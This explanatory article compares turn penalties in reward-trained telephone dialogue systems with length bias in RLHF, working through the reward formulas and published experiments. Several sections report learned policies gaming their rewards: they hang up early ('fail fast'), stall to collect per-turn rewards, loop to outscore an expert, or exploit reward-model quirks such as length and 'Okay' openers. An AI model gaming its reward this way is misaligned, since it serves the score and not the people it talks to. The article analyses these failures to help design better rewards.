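# Turn penalties in dialogue systems and length bias in RLHF: what one teaches about the other

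## Two ways to train a conversational system with rewards

A conversational system is a program that talks with people, by voice or in writing. Engineers can specify what it should say, or let it learn from a reward, a number that rates how well it did. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, the programs behind automated telephone services, began to use rewards in the late 1990s. Companies that build chatbots on large language models adopted the method about twenty years later. The two groups get their rewards from different sources and have had opposite problems with length.

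Suppose a caller rings a restaurant information line. A sensible system asks about the price range, part of town and kind of food before it names a restaurant, while a badly trained one names a restaurant without asking anything and then says goodbye.

Chatbots tend to err in the opposite direction, by saying too much. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 language models on 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2, more than two years newer, added the diameter in kilometres and miles, the mass, the composition, the Great Red Spot and a closing sentence that repeated the answer. The additions were correct, but the user hadn't asked for them. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked first of the 76 models on the overall measure, typically exceeding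 the shortest sufficient answer by about 23 characters.

The restaurant system used too few turns (a turn is one contribution by the system and the user's reply), while the chatbot used too many tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. One reply can have both faults. When Borisov and colleagues sent messages such as "help" or "fix this", to which the useful response is a short question, many models wrote at length instead of asking.

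### Reinforcement learning

Both kinds of system use reinforcement learning. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is turning the heater on or off. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 while the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to more reward.

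The algorithm maximises the cumulative reward over a whole run, called an episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1 they count in full. With γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

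Summing rewards over the whole episode matters in conversation because some actions help only later. A question such as "Which part of town?" brings no immediate benefit, but the answer lets the system make a better offer. An algorithm that maximized only the next step's reward would never learn to ask.

### The telephone system and its reward

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews the statistical systems that replaced hand-drawn flow charts in research. Such a system helps the caller with one kind of task, which its designers break into slots, the pieces of information the system has to fill in. The Cambridge restaurant system in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) has a database of about 150 restaurants. The caller narrows the search with three slots (area, price range and food type) and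 can ask for the phone number, address and postcode of the restaurant the system offers.

Filling three slots is hard because speech recognisers make mistakes. At the time of the review, they got 15% to 30% of words wrong in cars and public places. The system therefore can't observe the caller's goal directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible goal. After a noisy first sentence, the belief might give 60% to Indian food and 30% to Italian. If the caller repeats "Indian" and the recogniser again lists it among its guesses, the probability of Indian food rises. The policy takes the belief as its state and chooses the next action: ask for a slot, confirm a value, have the caller choose between the two likeliest values, offer a restaurant, or end the call. This set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process, the POMDP in the review's title.

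Learning a policy by the standard methods took on the order of 100,000 dialogues, far more than researchers could collect from people, so they wrote a user simulator, a program that plays the caller. It draws a goal at random, answers the system's questions in line with that goal, and passes its answers through an error model that garbles some of them. In *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017), Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues drew new values for 26 parameters of the simulated caller's behaviour for every dialogue and set the error rate to 0%, 15% or 30%. A simulator also lets researchers check whether a dialogue succeeded, because it records the caller's goal, which only the caller knows in a real dialogue. But the learning algorithm is very good at exploiting any inconsistency in the simulated user, and Young and colleagues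 warn that a policy with excellent scores in simulation can do poorly with real callers.

The usual reward for these systems is short enough to memorise:

reward = 20 × success − number of turns

Success is 1 if the system met the caller's whole goal and 0 if it did not. The 20 is the success bonus, and the 1 subtracted for each turn is the turn penalty, which Su and colleagues include "to encourage brevity". Dialogues in this domain typically take six or seven turns. A successful dialogue of seven turns scores 20 − 7 = 13, and a failed one of the same length scores −7. Casanueva and colleagues cap a dialogue at 25 turns, so a success on the last permitted turn scores −5, which is lower than the −4 for a failure after four turns. Rewards like this can lead to systems that stop too early.

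Discounting changes little here, because the dialogues are short and designers normally set γ to 0.99 or 1. At 0.99, the seven-turn success has a return of about 12.0 instead of 13, and an eighth turn would lower the return by about 1.12 instead of 1.

Benchmark results show the formula's effect in practice. On the Cambridge restaurant task without speech errors, a hand-written policy succeeded in every dialogue and averaged a reward of 14.0, which means it needed six turns on average. With 30% errors on the same task, its success rate fell to 89.6% and its reward to 9.3, or 8.6 turns per dialogue. A policy trained under the same conditions with DQN, a reinforcement learning method based on neural networks, succeeded in only 87.8% of dialogues but took about one turn fewer and earned a higher reward, 10.0. It ranks higher because of the exchange rate, which is the turn penalty divided by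 the success bonus. At 1/20, saving one turn makes up for a loss of five percentage points in the chance of success. The benchmark has no real callers, so it doesn't show whether they would also prefer the faster but slightly less reliable system.

### Learning the reward from preferences

No such formula exists for a good answer to an open question. It is hard to define what makes a reply to someone worried about a presentation kind and useful, but most people can compare two replies and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds a reward from such comparisons. Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps and gives the approximate quantities that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established it.

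Training starts with a language model that has learned only to continue text. Trainers first show it about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers instead of rambling. Next they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with the one people preferred, and use them to train a reward model. This network, usually the same language model with a small extra layer, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts and learns to raise their scores.

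The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The training loss is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the answer people chose. The loss is 0.69 if that answer had no lead and 0.13 if it led by two points. Each adjustment therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

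A reward model's score is harder to interpret than the telephone system's. A successful dialogue's score of 13 is a bonus of 20 minus 1 for each of seven turns. A reward model's score can't be broken down this way, because each label covers the answer as a whole. An annotator who prefers the longer of two answers may have liked its accuracy, tone, extra detail or look of thoroughness, and the label is the same in each case. Some labels don't come from annotators. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three sets of preference data. In the first, people had compared answers to general questions. In the second, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The third was synthetic, made by a program that prompted a model to produce good and bad replies and labelled them accordingly.

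In the last step, the language model itself is the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a now-common method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, here 16, and the reward model scores each one. The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

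Left to itself, this process drifts towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Trainers hold it back with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity to maximise becomes

score − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

For a single answer, one can estimate the divergence as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. Singhal and colleagues set λ to 0.04 in their standard runs, so an answer that the trained model gives 148 times as often as the starting model did has a log-ratio of 5 and loses 0.2 points. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its initial behaviour, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. The penalty has no separate term for length.

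RLHF is no longer the only form of reward-based training. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly reward outcomes that a program can check, such as a correct result or a passed test. According to Baldo and colleagues, preference models remain useful in open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where nobody can verify quality or define it completely.

### One reply at a time

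An episode is a whole conversation in the telephone system but a single reply in the usual RLHF set-up. The trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, the model answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. As Lambert points out, the answer does not affect the next prompt, so there is no later state to plan for and no use for a discount factor. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats one state and one action per episode as the field's common convention.

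The prompt may still contain a long conversation. For example, Baldo and colleagues give their counselling model the exchange with a patient so far and train it to write the next reply. But the reward doesn't account for anything that happens after that reply. If the model asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants before answering, the reward model scores the question without seeing the user's answer or the improved help that would have followed. This puts the question at a disadvantage compared with a full answer based on a guess.

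The single-reply convention persists partly because training on conversations takes more computation. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes standard training as still focused mainly on single-turn accuracy, notes that training on conversations requires generating a complete interaction for every update. *DIAL* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on a realistic user simulator, which the telephone systems also relied on. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) is one exception to the convention. It treats a customer conversation as a decision process in which the state is the history so far, the discount factor is below 1, and the reward can arrive when the customer buys something or the problem is solved. This setup is much closer to the restaurant system than to ordinary RLHF.

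A trainer can change the number of turns per episode, but a deeper difference is where the incentive on length comes from. In the telephone system, the turn penalty is one number that a designer put in the reward formula for a stated purpose, and a designer who thinks it too high can halve it and train again. RLHF has no corresponding number. Its reward model learns whatever regularities the comparisons contain, including some that nobody intended. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model against a reward model fitted to the judgements of clinical psychologists, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A reward model can learn a preference for length in the same way. Singhal and colleagues traced the longer answers that RLHF produces mainly to reward models that had learned length biases from preference data. A developer who wants to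 know how much another hundred tokens changes the reward has to measure it.

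## How a cost per turn makes a system cut conversations short

A designer can halve the turn cost and retrain the system, but still needs to know what a given value will do. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treats dialogue design as an optimisation problem. The designer defines the cost of a conversation, and the system searches for the strategy with the lowest expected cost. In one example, which is small enough to solve by hand, the system only has to get a day and a month from a caller.

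### Asking for a date

The system pays Wi for every interaction, We for every wrong value and Wf for every value still missing at the end. Saying goodbye counts as an interaction too. There are three strategies to compare:

- Close at once. This takes one interaction and leaves both values missing, so it costs Wi + 2Wf.
- Ask one open question, such as "Which date?", and close. The expected cost is 2Wi + 2p₁We, where p₁ is the chance that the speech recogniser gets a value wrong after an open question.
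- Ask for the day, ask for the month, and close. The expected cost is 3Wi + 2p₂We, where p₂ is the error rate after a specific question.

Normally p₂ is smaller than p₁, because a recogniser that expects only a month has few words to confuse.

As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from Levin and colleagues, suppose a wrong value costs 10, a missing value costs 5, and the error rates are 25% for the open question and 10% for the specific ones. The three strategies then cost Wi + 10, 2Wi + 5 and 3Wi + 2.

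| Turn cost Wi | Close at once | One open question | Two specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | **5** |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | **8** |
| 4 | 14 | **13** | 14 |
| 6 | **16** | 17 | 20 |

Splitting the open question in two lowers the expected number of wrong values from 0.5 to 0.2, which reduces the expected penalty for errors by 3, so two questions are best when the penalty per turn is below 3. Asking only the open question, compared with asking nothing, replaces a penalty of 10 for two missing values with an expected penalty of 5 for wrong ones, so one question is best when the penalty per turn is between 3 and 5. Above 5, the best strategy is to hang up without asking anything. A system that does this is working as specified, because no other strategy has a lower total penalty under the formula it was given.

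Poor speech recognition can have the same effect even if the formula doesn't change. If the turn cost stays at 2, where two questions were clearly best, but the error rates rise to 45% and 35%, both ways of asking cost 13 and closing at once costs 12. Asking for a value avoids the penalty of 5 for a missing value but risks the penalty of 10 for a wrong one, so above a 50% error rate a question would not be worth asking even if turns were free. A designer who sets the costs in a quiet laboratory could end up with a system that asks no questions when it is used in a noisy car.

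If a wrong date really does twice the harm of a missing one, a system that mishears almost half of what callers say probably should give up, ideally by passing the call to a person. The turn penalty becomes a problem when it is larger than the inconvenience another question causes the caller. Nobody can tell from the formula whether it is, because the designer chooses Wi.

### When another question pays for itself

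The same comparison works for the reward in the restaurant system. The system should ask again only if

(rise in the probability of success) × (success bonus) > turn cost

Dividing the turn penalty by the success bonus gives the smallest rise in the probability of success that justifies another turn, here five percentage points. If failure also carries a penalty, the divisor is the bonus plus the size of that penalty, because turning a failure into a success both gains the bonus and avoids the penalty.

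Under this rule, the system stops asking for confirmation once it is confident enough. If "Did you say Indian?" takes one turn, at a cost of 1, and removes all doubt, a system that is 90% sure should ask, because the ten points of certainty it gains are worth 2. At 96%, it would gain only four points, worth 0.8, so it should go ahead without asking. The threshold is 95%. If the turn cost rises to 5, the threshold falls to 75%, and the system would act on a guess that is wrong for almost one caller in four.

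The rule needs care when questions are worth asking only in combination. Say there are five areas and five kinds of food, all equally likely, and the caller accepts only the right pair. A blind guess succeeds 4% of the time. Asking about the area raises that to 20%, and asking about the food as well raises it to 100% if the recogniser makes no mistakes. With a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 4 per turn, each turn has to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The first question raises it by only 16, so it doesn't seem worth asking, but the two together raise it by 96, well above the 40 required. The rule therefore has to use the rise from the best continuation of the conversation, including later questions. Reinforcement learning can take this into account, but only once the system has tried the continuation often enough to find out that it works.

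### Silence as a stage of training

Levin and colleagues encountered this in an experiment with a flight-information service. They estimated a model of the caller from data and trained the system through conversations with this simulated caller. The cost had four terms: the number of interactions, the number of records the system fetched from the database, a penalty for presenting more flights than a caller can take in, and a penalty for ending without presenting any.

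After a few dialogues, the system had learned to close the conversation immediately. Its attempts at anything else were still close to random, and closing immediately drew a smaller penalty than a random series of questions and database searches that helped no one. Longer strategies replaced it as training went on. The final one, after 23 epochs (rounds of training), was fairly complex and much like those that several research groups had designed by hand. It gathered the information needed for a search, fetched the flights and presented them before closing. The penalties were reasonable, and the system had closed immediately only because it hadn't yet found a better strategy.

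A system can also get stuck at that stage. In *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2017) trained agents to plan a trip with a simulated user by booking a flight and a hotel with compatible dates. An agent lost 1 point per turn, gained 120 for success and lost 60 for failure. Success was therefore worth 180 points more than failure, so an extra turn was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about half a percentage point. The restaurant system needed a much larger gain of 1/20, or five percentage points. Even so, when an agent's early dialogues seldom succeeded, it easily learned to "fail fast", ending the conversation at once to avoid further turn penalties.

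Their rewards explain why. An agent that gives up on the first turn scores −61, while one that talks for the full 60 turns and fails scores −120. A 20-turn dialogue scores better on average than giving up only if it succeeds more than 10.6% of the time, and a 60-turn dialogue only if it succeeds more than about 33% of the time. An untrained agent on a task this complicated may succeed much less often than either. Once it has learned to give up, it no longer produces the successful dialogues that would teach it to continue. Peng and colleagues call this behaviour locally optimal, meaning that small changes to it lower the score although a much better behaviour exists. They mention it to explain their training method and don't report how often it happened.

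Their remedy did not change the turn cost. The team first had a rule-based agent hold 100 dialogues, then added these to the stored experience that the learning agent trained on. They kept those examples in the store until the learning agent succeeded at least as often as the rule-based one. This works because the formula already favoured long, successful conversations. In the date example with a turn cost of 6, good examples would not help, because closing at once is the best strategy.

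### Why a constant per turn is not neutral

Subtracting the same penalty for every turn can favour one behaviour over another because a dialogue system influences when the conversation ends, and therefore the total penalty. If every dialogue lasted exactly seven turns, a penalty of 1 per turn would lower every score by 7 and leave the ranking unchanged.

The restaurant reward is 20 for success minus 1 per turn, with a limit of 25 turns. Changing only the per-turn amount can change which plan scores best. If each turn adds 1 instead, a success after four turns scores 24, and a failure that lasts to the limit scores 25. The best plan is then to stall until the last turn and only then give the caller the restaurant, for a score of 45. If each turn subtracts 5, a seven-turn success scores −15, while hanging up after one turn scores −5. Success then beats hanging up only if it comes within four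 turns.

Reinforcement learning treats a finished episode as a state that the system never leaves and that yields zero reward from then on. Ending the conversation therefore raises the total reward if the remaining turns would each be negative, and lowers it if they would each be positive. A constant reward or penalty per turn would not affect when the system ends the conversation only if it were still applied at every step afterward. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to 100 whether the conversation ends now or in ten turns.

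This problem is harder to notice when the reward is learned, because it can come from a seemingly technical choice about how to compute the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert and a network scores each step by how much it resembles the expert's. One common way of turning the network's output into a reward gives only positive numbers, which encourages the agent to stay in the episode, while another gives only negative numbers, which encourages it to leave.

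In a worked example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert reaches a goal in two steps, from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The fully trained network gives these steps rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48. It gives a step back from state 2 to state 1 about zero, because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first step earns about 1.06, more than the expert it is supposed to copy, because it collects the first reward twice and still reaches the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by also learning a reward for the state after the end, instead of leaving it at zero.

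The harm a negative constant does depends on the ways an episode can end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and mixed-sign rewards in several small simulated environments. With positive rewards, the agents never learned the task and always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in two environments where the only way to finish early was to complete the task. In GoToDoor, which has several kinds of ending, agents trained with negative rewards had shorter episodes than those trained with mixed-sign rewards but succeeded less often. A telephone dialogue is more like GoToDoor, since it can end with the right restaurant, the wrong one or none at all.

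Some designers choose the sign of the reward deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricted its learned rewards to negative values in a landing task, because ending an episode there generally meant success. *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026), which studies an agent that gathers information by asking questions, still combines a penalty per step with a final bonus of 10. In its first test condition, a dialogue ends only when the agent has learned enough about every topic or after 25 turns. The agent can't quit early, so the step penalty can only encourage it to finish the job sooner. A further condition also ends the dialogue when a measure of stalling reaches 0.10. In principle, an agent that is unlikely to succeed could then stall to avoid further step penalties, although one version of the agent is also penalized for stalling.

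Good scores can hide a bias towards ending early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state and finish. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping will excel at the −1 task without having learned anything about it, but do badly at the +1 task. Similarly, a low average number of turns is weak evidence that a dialogue system is efficient unless one also knows how the dialogues ended.

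### Adding reward without changing the best policy

Designers often want to reward a system along the way, since it learns slowly from a bonus that arrives only at the end. Adding these rewards is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong in the same way as a positive constant. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, describes a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its makers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

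Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can stand for how promising that state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the extra reward for a whole episode is the sum of all the rises and falls in potential. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If the end always has potential zero, every episode from a given start gets the same total, however long it lasts and whatever happens in it. The best policy therefore stays the best. The bicycle's extra reward lacked the deductions for moving away, so a circle earned something on each round.

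In the restaurant system, the potential might be 2 for every slot the caller has filled. The system would gain 2 points each for area, price range and food type, then lose all 6 when the dialogue ended. If the caller withdrew a choice, the system would lose 2 points until it had a new one. A designer who forgot the final deduction would be rewarding the system for filling slots whether or not the caller ever got a restaurant. A turn penalty takes away 1 point every turn, as a falling potential would, but it doesn't have this form because the system doesn't get those points back at the end. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the task, any added reward that isn't a difference in potential can make a worse policy look best.

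Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to the Cambridge restaurant system in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*. They trained a neural network on simulated dialogues to predict the final score from the turns, and used its output at each turn as the potential. The underlying reward was the usual one for this task, including the turn cost. In simulation, the system learned faster with the extra signal than without it, and faster than with a hand-made potential that required knowledge of the caller's goal.

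Shaping can help with the trap that Peng and colleagues described, because it gives an agent some credit for progress before the agent has completed a booking. But shaping can't fix a badly chosen turn penalty. If hanging up is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy after shaping, and the system may learn it sooner.

### The discount factor as a hidden turn cost

A system can learn to keep conversations short even if its reward contains no turn penalty. Williams and Zweig (2016), in *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, gave a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, and set the discount factor to 0.95 so that the system would finish faster. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) used the same method in *Hybrid Code Networks*. A success on turn T is worth 0.95^(T−1), which is 1 on the first turn,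 0.74 on the seventh and 0.51 on the fourteenth.

Each extra turn reduces the system's expected remaining reward by 5%, so the system should ask another question only if 0.95 times the new chance of success is greater than the current chance. If the current chance is 80%, the question has to raise it above 84.2%, close to the 85% required under the restaurant reward. If the current chance is 20%, the question has to raise it only above 21.1%, compared with 25% under the restaurant reward. The discount penalizes an extra turn less when success is unlikely because there is less expected reward to lose.

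If a system receives a discounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, hanging up early gives 0, the same as failing after a long conversation. Any chance of success is therefore better than hanging up, so the system has no incentive to fail fast. Learning from scratch can still be difficult. Williams and Zweig found that training on a few example dialogues before reinforcement learning made the learning faster on average and its results less variable.

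The discount can still make a system skip a useful question when it is already fairly confident. If the designer adds a penalty for failure, the discount also gives the system a reason to put off failing, because a penalty of 1 counts in full on the first turn but only 0.51 on the fourteenth. A doomed conversation may therefore go on longer than it should.

### Premature offers and skipped confirmations

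The crudest way for a system to cut a conversation short is to hang up at once. It can also recommend a restaurant before it knows enough about what the user wants, or act on something it may have misheard without confirming it. Both save a turn, and both can look like good service if the guess is right.

Suppose a caller's first sentence leaves the system 60% sure that they want Indian food, and one more question would raise the chance of a correct offer to 90%. If success earns a bonus of 20, that 30-point gain adds 6 to the expected reward. The system will therefore ask the question if the turn penalty is 1, but offer Indian food prematurely if it is 7. This assumes that a wrong offer ends in failure. If the caller can say "No, Italian" and carry on, a wrong offer only adds a turn, and offering early may be a sensible way of asking.

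The size of the failure penalty also matters. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* (2018), whose simulated movie-booking agent loses 1 point per turn, cites its team's earlier finding that a higher success bonus or a lower failure penalty makes systems take more risks. Designers can also rule out some early offers directly. Williams and colleagues wrote if-then rules that allow the system to offer a restaurant only after the database has returned results. Such a rule applies whatever the reward, but it doesn't ensure that the system searched for what the caller wanted.

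The DQN policy from the restaurant benchmark fits this pattern. It was about a turn faster than the hand-written policy but slightly less reliable. We can't tell from the average scores whether it saved the turn by dropping a confirmation, making offers earlier or doing something else.

An experiment with people shows why a skipped confirmation needs careful interpretation. *Dialogue Systems*, a 2003 MIT lecture, describes NJFun, a telephone guide to leisure activities in New Jersey. Its developers collected 311 dialogues with test users in which the system chose randomly among the permitted actions, then computed the best policy from them. In the lecture's example, a user asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The system confirms the place and the time but not the activity, although its confidence in all three is equally high.

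A turn cost can't explain why NJFun's learned policy left out the confirmation, because the reward didn't include one. It was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Asking for confirmation may have carried a risk, since the recogniser can mishear the reply. Chance may also have contributed, because the 311 training dialogues had to cover 62 states with a choice of actions in each. Task completion rose from 52% in training, when the system chose at random, to 64% in 124 test dialogues with the learned policy. That compares the policies as a whole, so it doesn't show that leaving out the confirmation helped.

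Su and colleagues did test a turn cost with real users. They trained restaurant systems from a random starting policy in 400 dialogues with people recruited online, and reported rising rewards and no tendency to hang up. Their curves average over 100 dialogues at a time and over three policies, so a brief period of early closing would be hard to see. Immediate closing is therefore documented in calculations and in simulation, but not with real callers. Neither NJFun's developers nor Su and colleagues varied the turn cost, so their experiments could not have shown whether a higher one makes a system cut people off.

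## Setting the weight between success and turns by hand

To find out what a higher turn cost does, someone has to train the same system under several values and compare the results. Not every change to the reward makes a difference, though. If failure earns nothing, a policy that succeeds with probability p and takes T turns on average has an average reward of

p × success bonus − T × turn cost

Doubling both the success bonus and the turn penalty doubles every policy's reward without changing the ranking, so only the ratio of bonus to penalty affects which policy is best. With a penalty of 1 per turn and the usual bonus of 20, an extra turn must raise the probability of success by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile. A bonus of 10 would raise that threshold to ten points, and a bonus of 100 would lower it to one.

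Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can follow one of three policies. A quick one succeeds 60% of the time in four turns, a medium one 75% of the time in six, and a thorough one 80% of the time in eight. Moving from quick to medium gains 7.5 percentage points of success per extra turn, and moving from medium to thorough gains 2.5. The medium policy is therefore best if the designer treats a turn as worth between 2.5 and 7.5 points. With a penalty of 1 per turn, that corresponds to a success bonus between about 13 and 40. Raising the bonus from 20 to 35 would not change the system's behavior, but raising it from 38 to 42 would make its dialogues two turns longer.

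### Choosing by intuition

Reinforcement learning was appealing partly because it would take the guesswork out of dialogue design. In the position paper *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Paek (2006) objected that much of the guesswork had moved to setting the reward. The system's behaviour was very sensitive to the turn penalty and the final reward, yet these were "almost always set by intuition, not data".

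Paek was thinking of the developers who would maintain such systems. If a customer complains about one odd question, the author of a hand-written system can find the rule behind it and edit it. With a learned policy, the same repair may mean changing the reward, the discount factor or the state description and then training again, which may change other actions as well. Paek expected many developers to keep the default reward without understanding it and later be puzzled by what the system did. The paper doesn't test how sensitive behaviour is to the reward. The three invented policies suggest that it varies, because the same system can behave identically after a large change in the bonus and very differently after a small one.

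A second objection was that the reward stays fixed while callers differ. Someone buying an airline ticket probably wants a short call, but someone comparing prices for a holiday may be happy to keep talking. For the second caller, Paek suggested lowering the penalty for continuing and increasing the reward for a longer dialogue. The reward could depend on the type of user, or the system could switch between separately trained policies as the type becomes clearer. Lowering the penalty is safer than rewarding length, because a system that earns something for every turn can increase its reward by stalling.

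Paek also thought it unfair to judge a hand-written system by a reward that its designer had never tried to maximise. The restaurant benchmark did this when it ranked the DQN policy above the hand-written one at 30% speech errors. The hand-written policy gained 1.7 points of success per extra turn, so any success bonus above about 59 would reverse the ranking.

Six years after Paek's paper, El Asri (2012) wrote that there was still no general framework for defining the reward, and that most designers relied on experience and intuition.

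### A search over six tasks

In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) tried to replace the default weight with one found by search. They wrote that if the success bonus is too large, the learning algorithm becomes insensitive to irritating actions, such as asking the caller to repeat, as long as the dialogue eventually succeeds, and that if it is too small, the system makes premature offers.

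The obvious search trains a new policy for every candidate weighting. Ultes and colleagues instead trained a single policy that takes the weighting as an input, a method called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Their reward was

w × 40 for success − (1 − w) × 2 for each turn

where w is the weight on success. At w = 0.5 this is the usual bonus of 20 and cost of 1. At w = 0.1 a turn has to add 45 percentage points to the probability of success, and at w = 0.9 only about half a point.

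The learning algorithm estimates the value of an action from earlier dialogues, giving more influence to those that resemble the current situation. Ultes and colleagues included the weights in this measure of similarity, so a dialogue held under one weighting also informs the estimates for others. During training, the program drew random weights for each dialogue. Afterwards, the team could set w to any value and see how the policy behaved.

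They did this for six tasks. Four were finding a restaurant or a hotel in Cambridge or San Francisco, and the other two were finding a television and finding a laptop. For each task they trained on 3,000 dialogues with simulated callers and an error model that corrupted 15% of what the callers meant. They then tested nine weightings, from 0.1 to 0.9, with 300 dialogues each, and averaged the results over five training runs.

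The success curves all rose with w up to a point and then levelled off, because a larger bonus can't raise success once the system already asks every question that helps. The team picked a weight for each task by hand, looking at the success rate and the average length. They chose points near the start of the plateau but not right at its edge, in case the method had misplaced it. They then rescaled the rewards so that a turn cost 1 again, trained ordinary policies on 4,000 dialogues, and compared these with policies trained on the standard bonus of 20.

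| Task | Chosen bonus | Success a turn must add (points) | Success rate, bonus 20 | Success rate, chosen bonus | Turns, bonus 20 | Turns, chosen bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 7.1 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 3.3 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 2.1 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 3.3 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
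| Televisions | 30 | 3.3 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 47 | 2.1 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The success rate changed significantly in all six tasks and rose in five of them. Laptops gained most, ten points, for 1.2 extra turns. A caller can narrow the laptop search by eleven criteria, compared with three for Cambridge restaurants, so it is plausible that the harder task needs a larger bonus. The number of criteria can't be the whole explanation, however. Televisions and both San Francisco tasks have six each, and they did not all get the same bonus. (The paper's text assigns the weights for the two San Francisco tasks the other way round from its results table, so those two bonuses may be swapped.)

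In the Cambridge restaurant task, the search gave a poor weighting. The new policy lost 2.6 points of success and saved a tenth of a turn, a loss of 26 points per turn saved. A turn is worth only seven points even under the new reward, so the policy trained with the bonus of 14 scores worse under that bonus than the one trained with 20. Ultes and colleagues traced the mistake to the combined policy's success curve, which differed from the curve they got by training a separate policy for each weighting. They suspected that their measure of resemblance was at fault and suggested setting a minimum weight on success. The search was meant to avoid the need for separate policies, which took 9,000 dialogues per task to train, three times as many as the search.

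Even under the old reward, with its bonus of 20, the new policies score higher than the old ones in all five tasks, although for San Francisco restaurants the margin is within rounding error. The new television policy averages 8.7 and the old one 7.7, and for laptops the figures are 2.2 and 1.4. A baseline that had fully maximised its own reward would have scored at least as well under it as any other policy, so the baseline had evidently not done so after 4,000 dialogues. The larger bonus probably helped the algorithm find a better policy that the old reward already favoured, so the five improvements in the table don't establish that a bonus of 20 undervalued success. The choice of bonus affects both how much a turn matters and how easily the system learns, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

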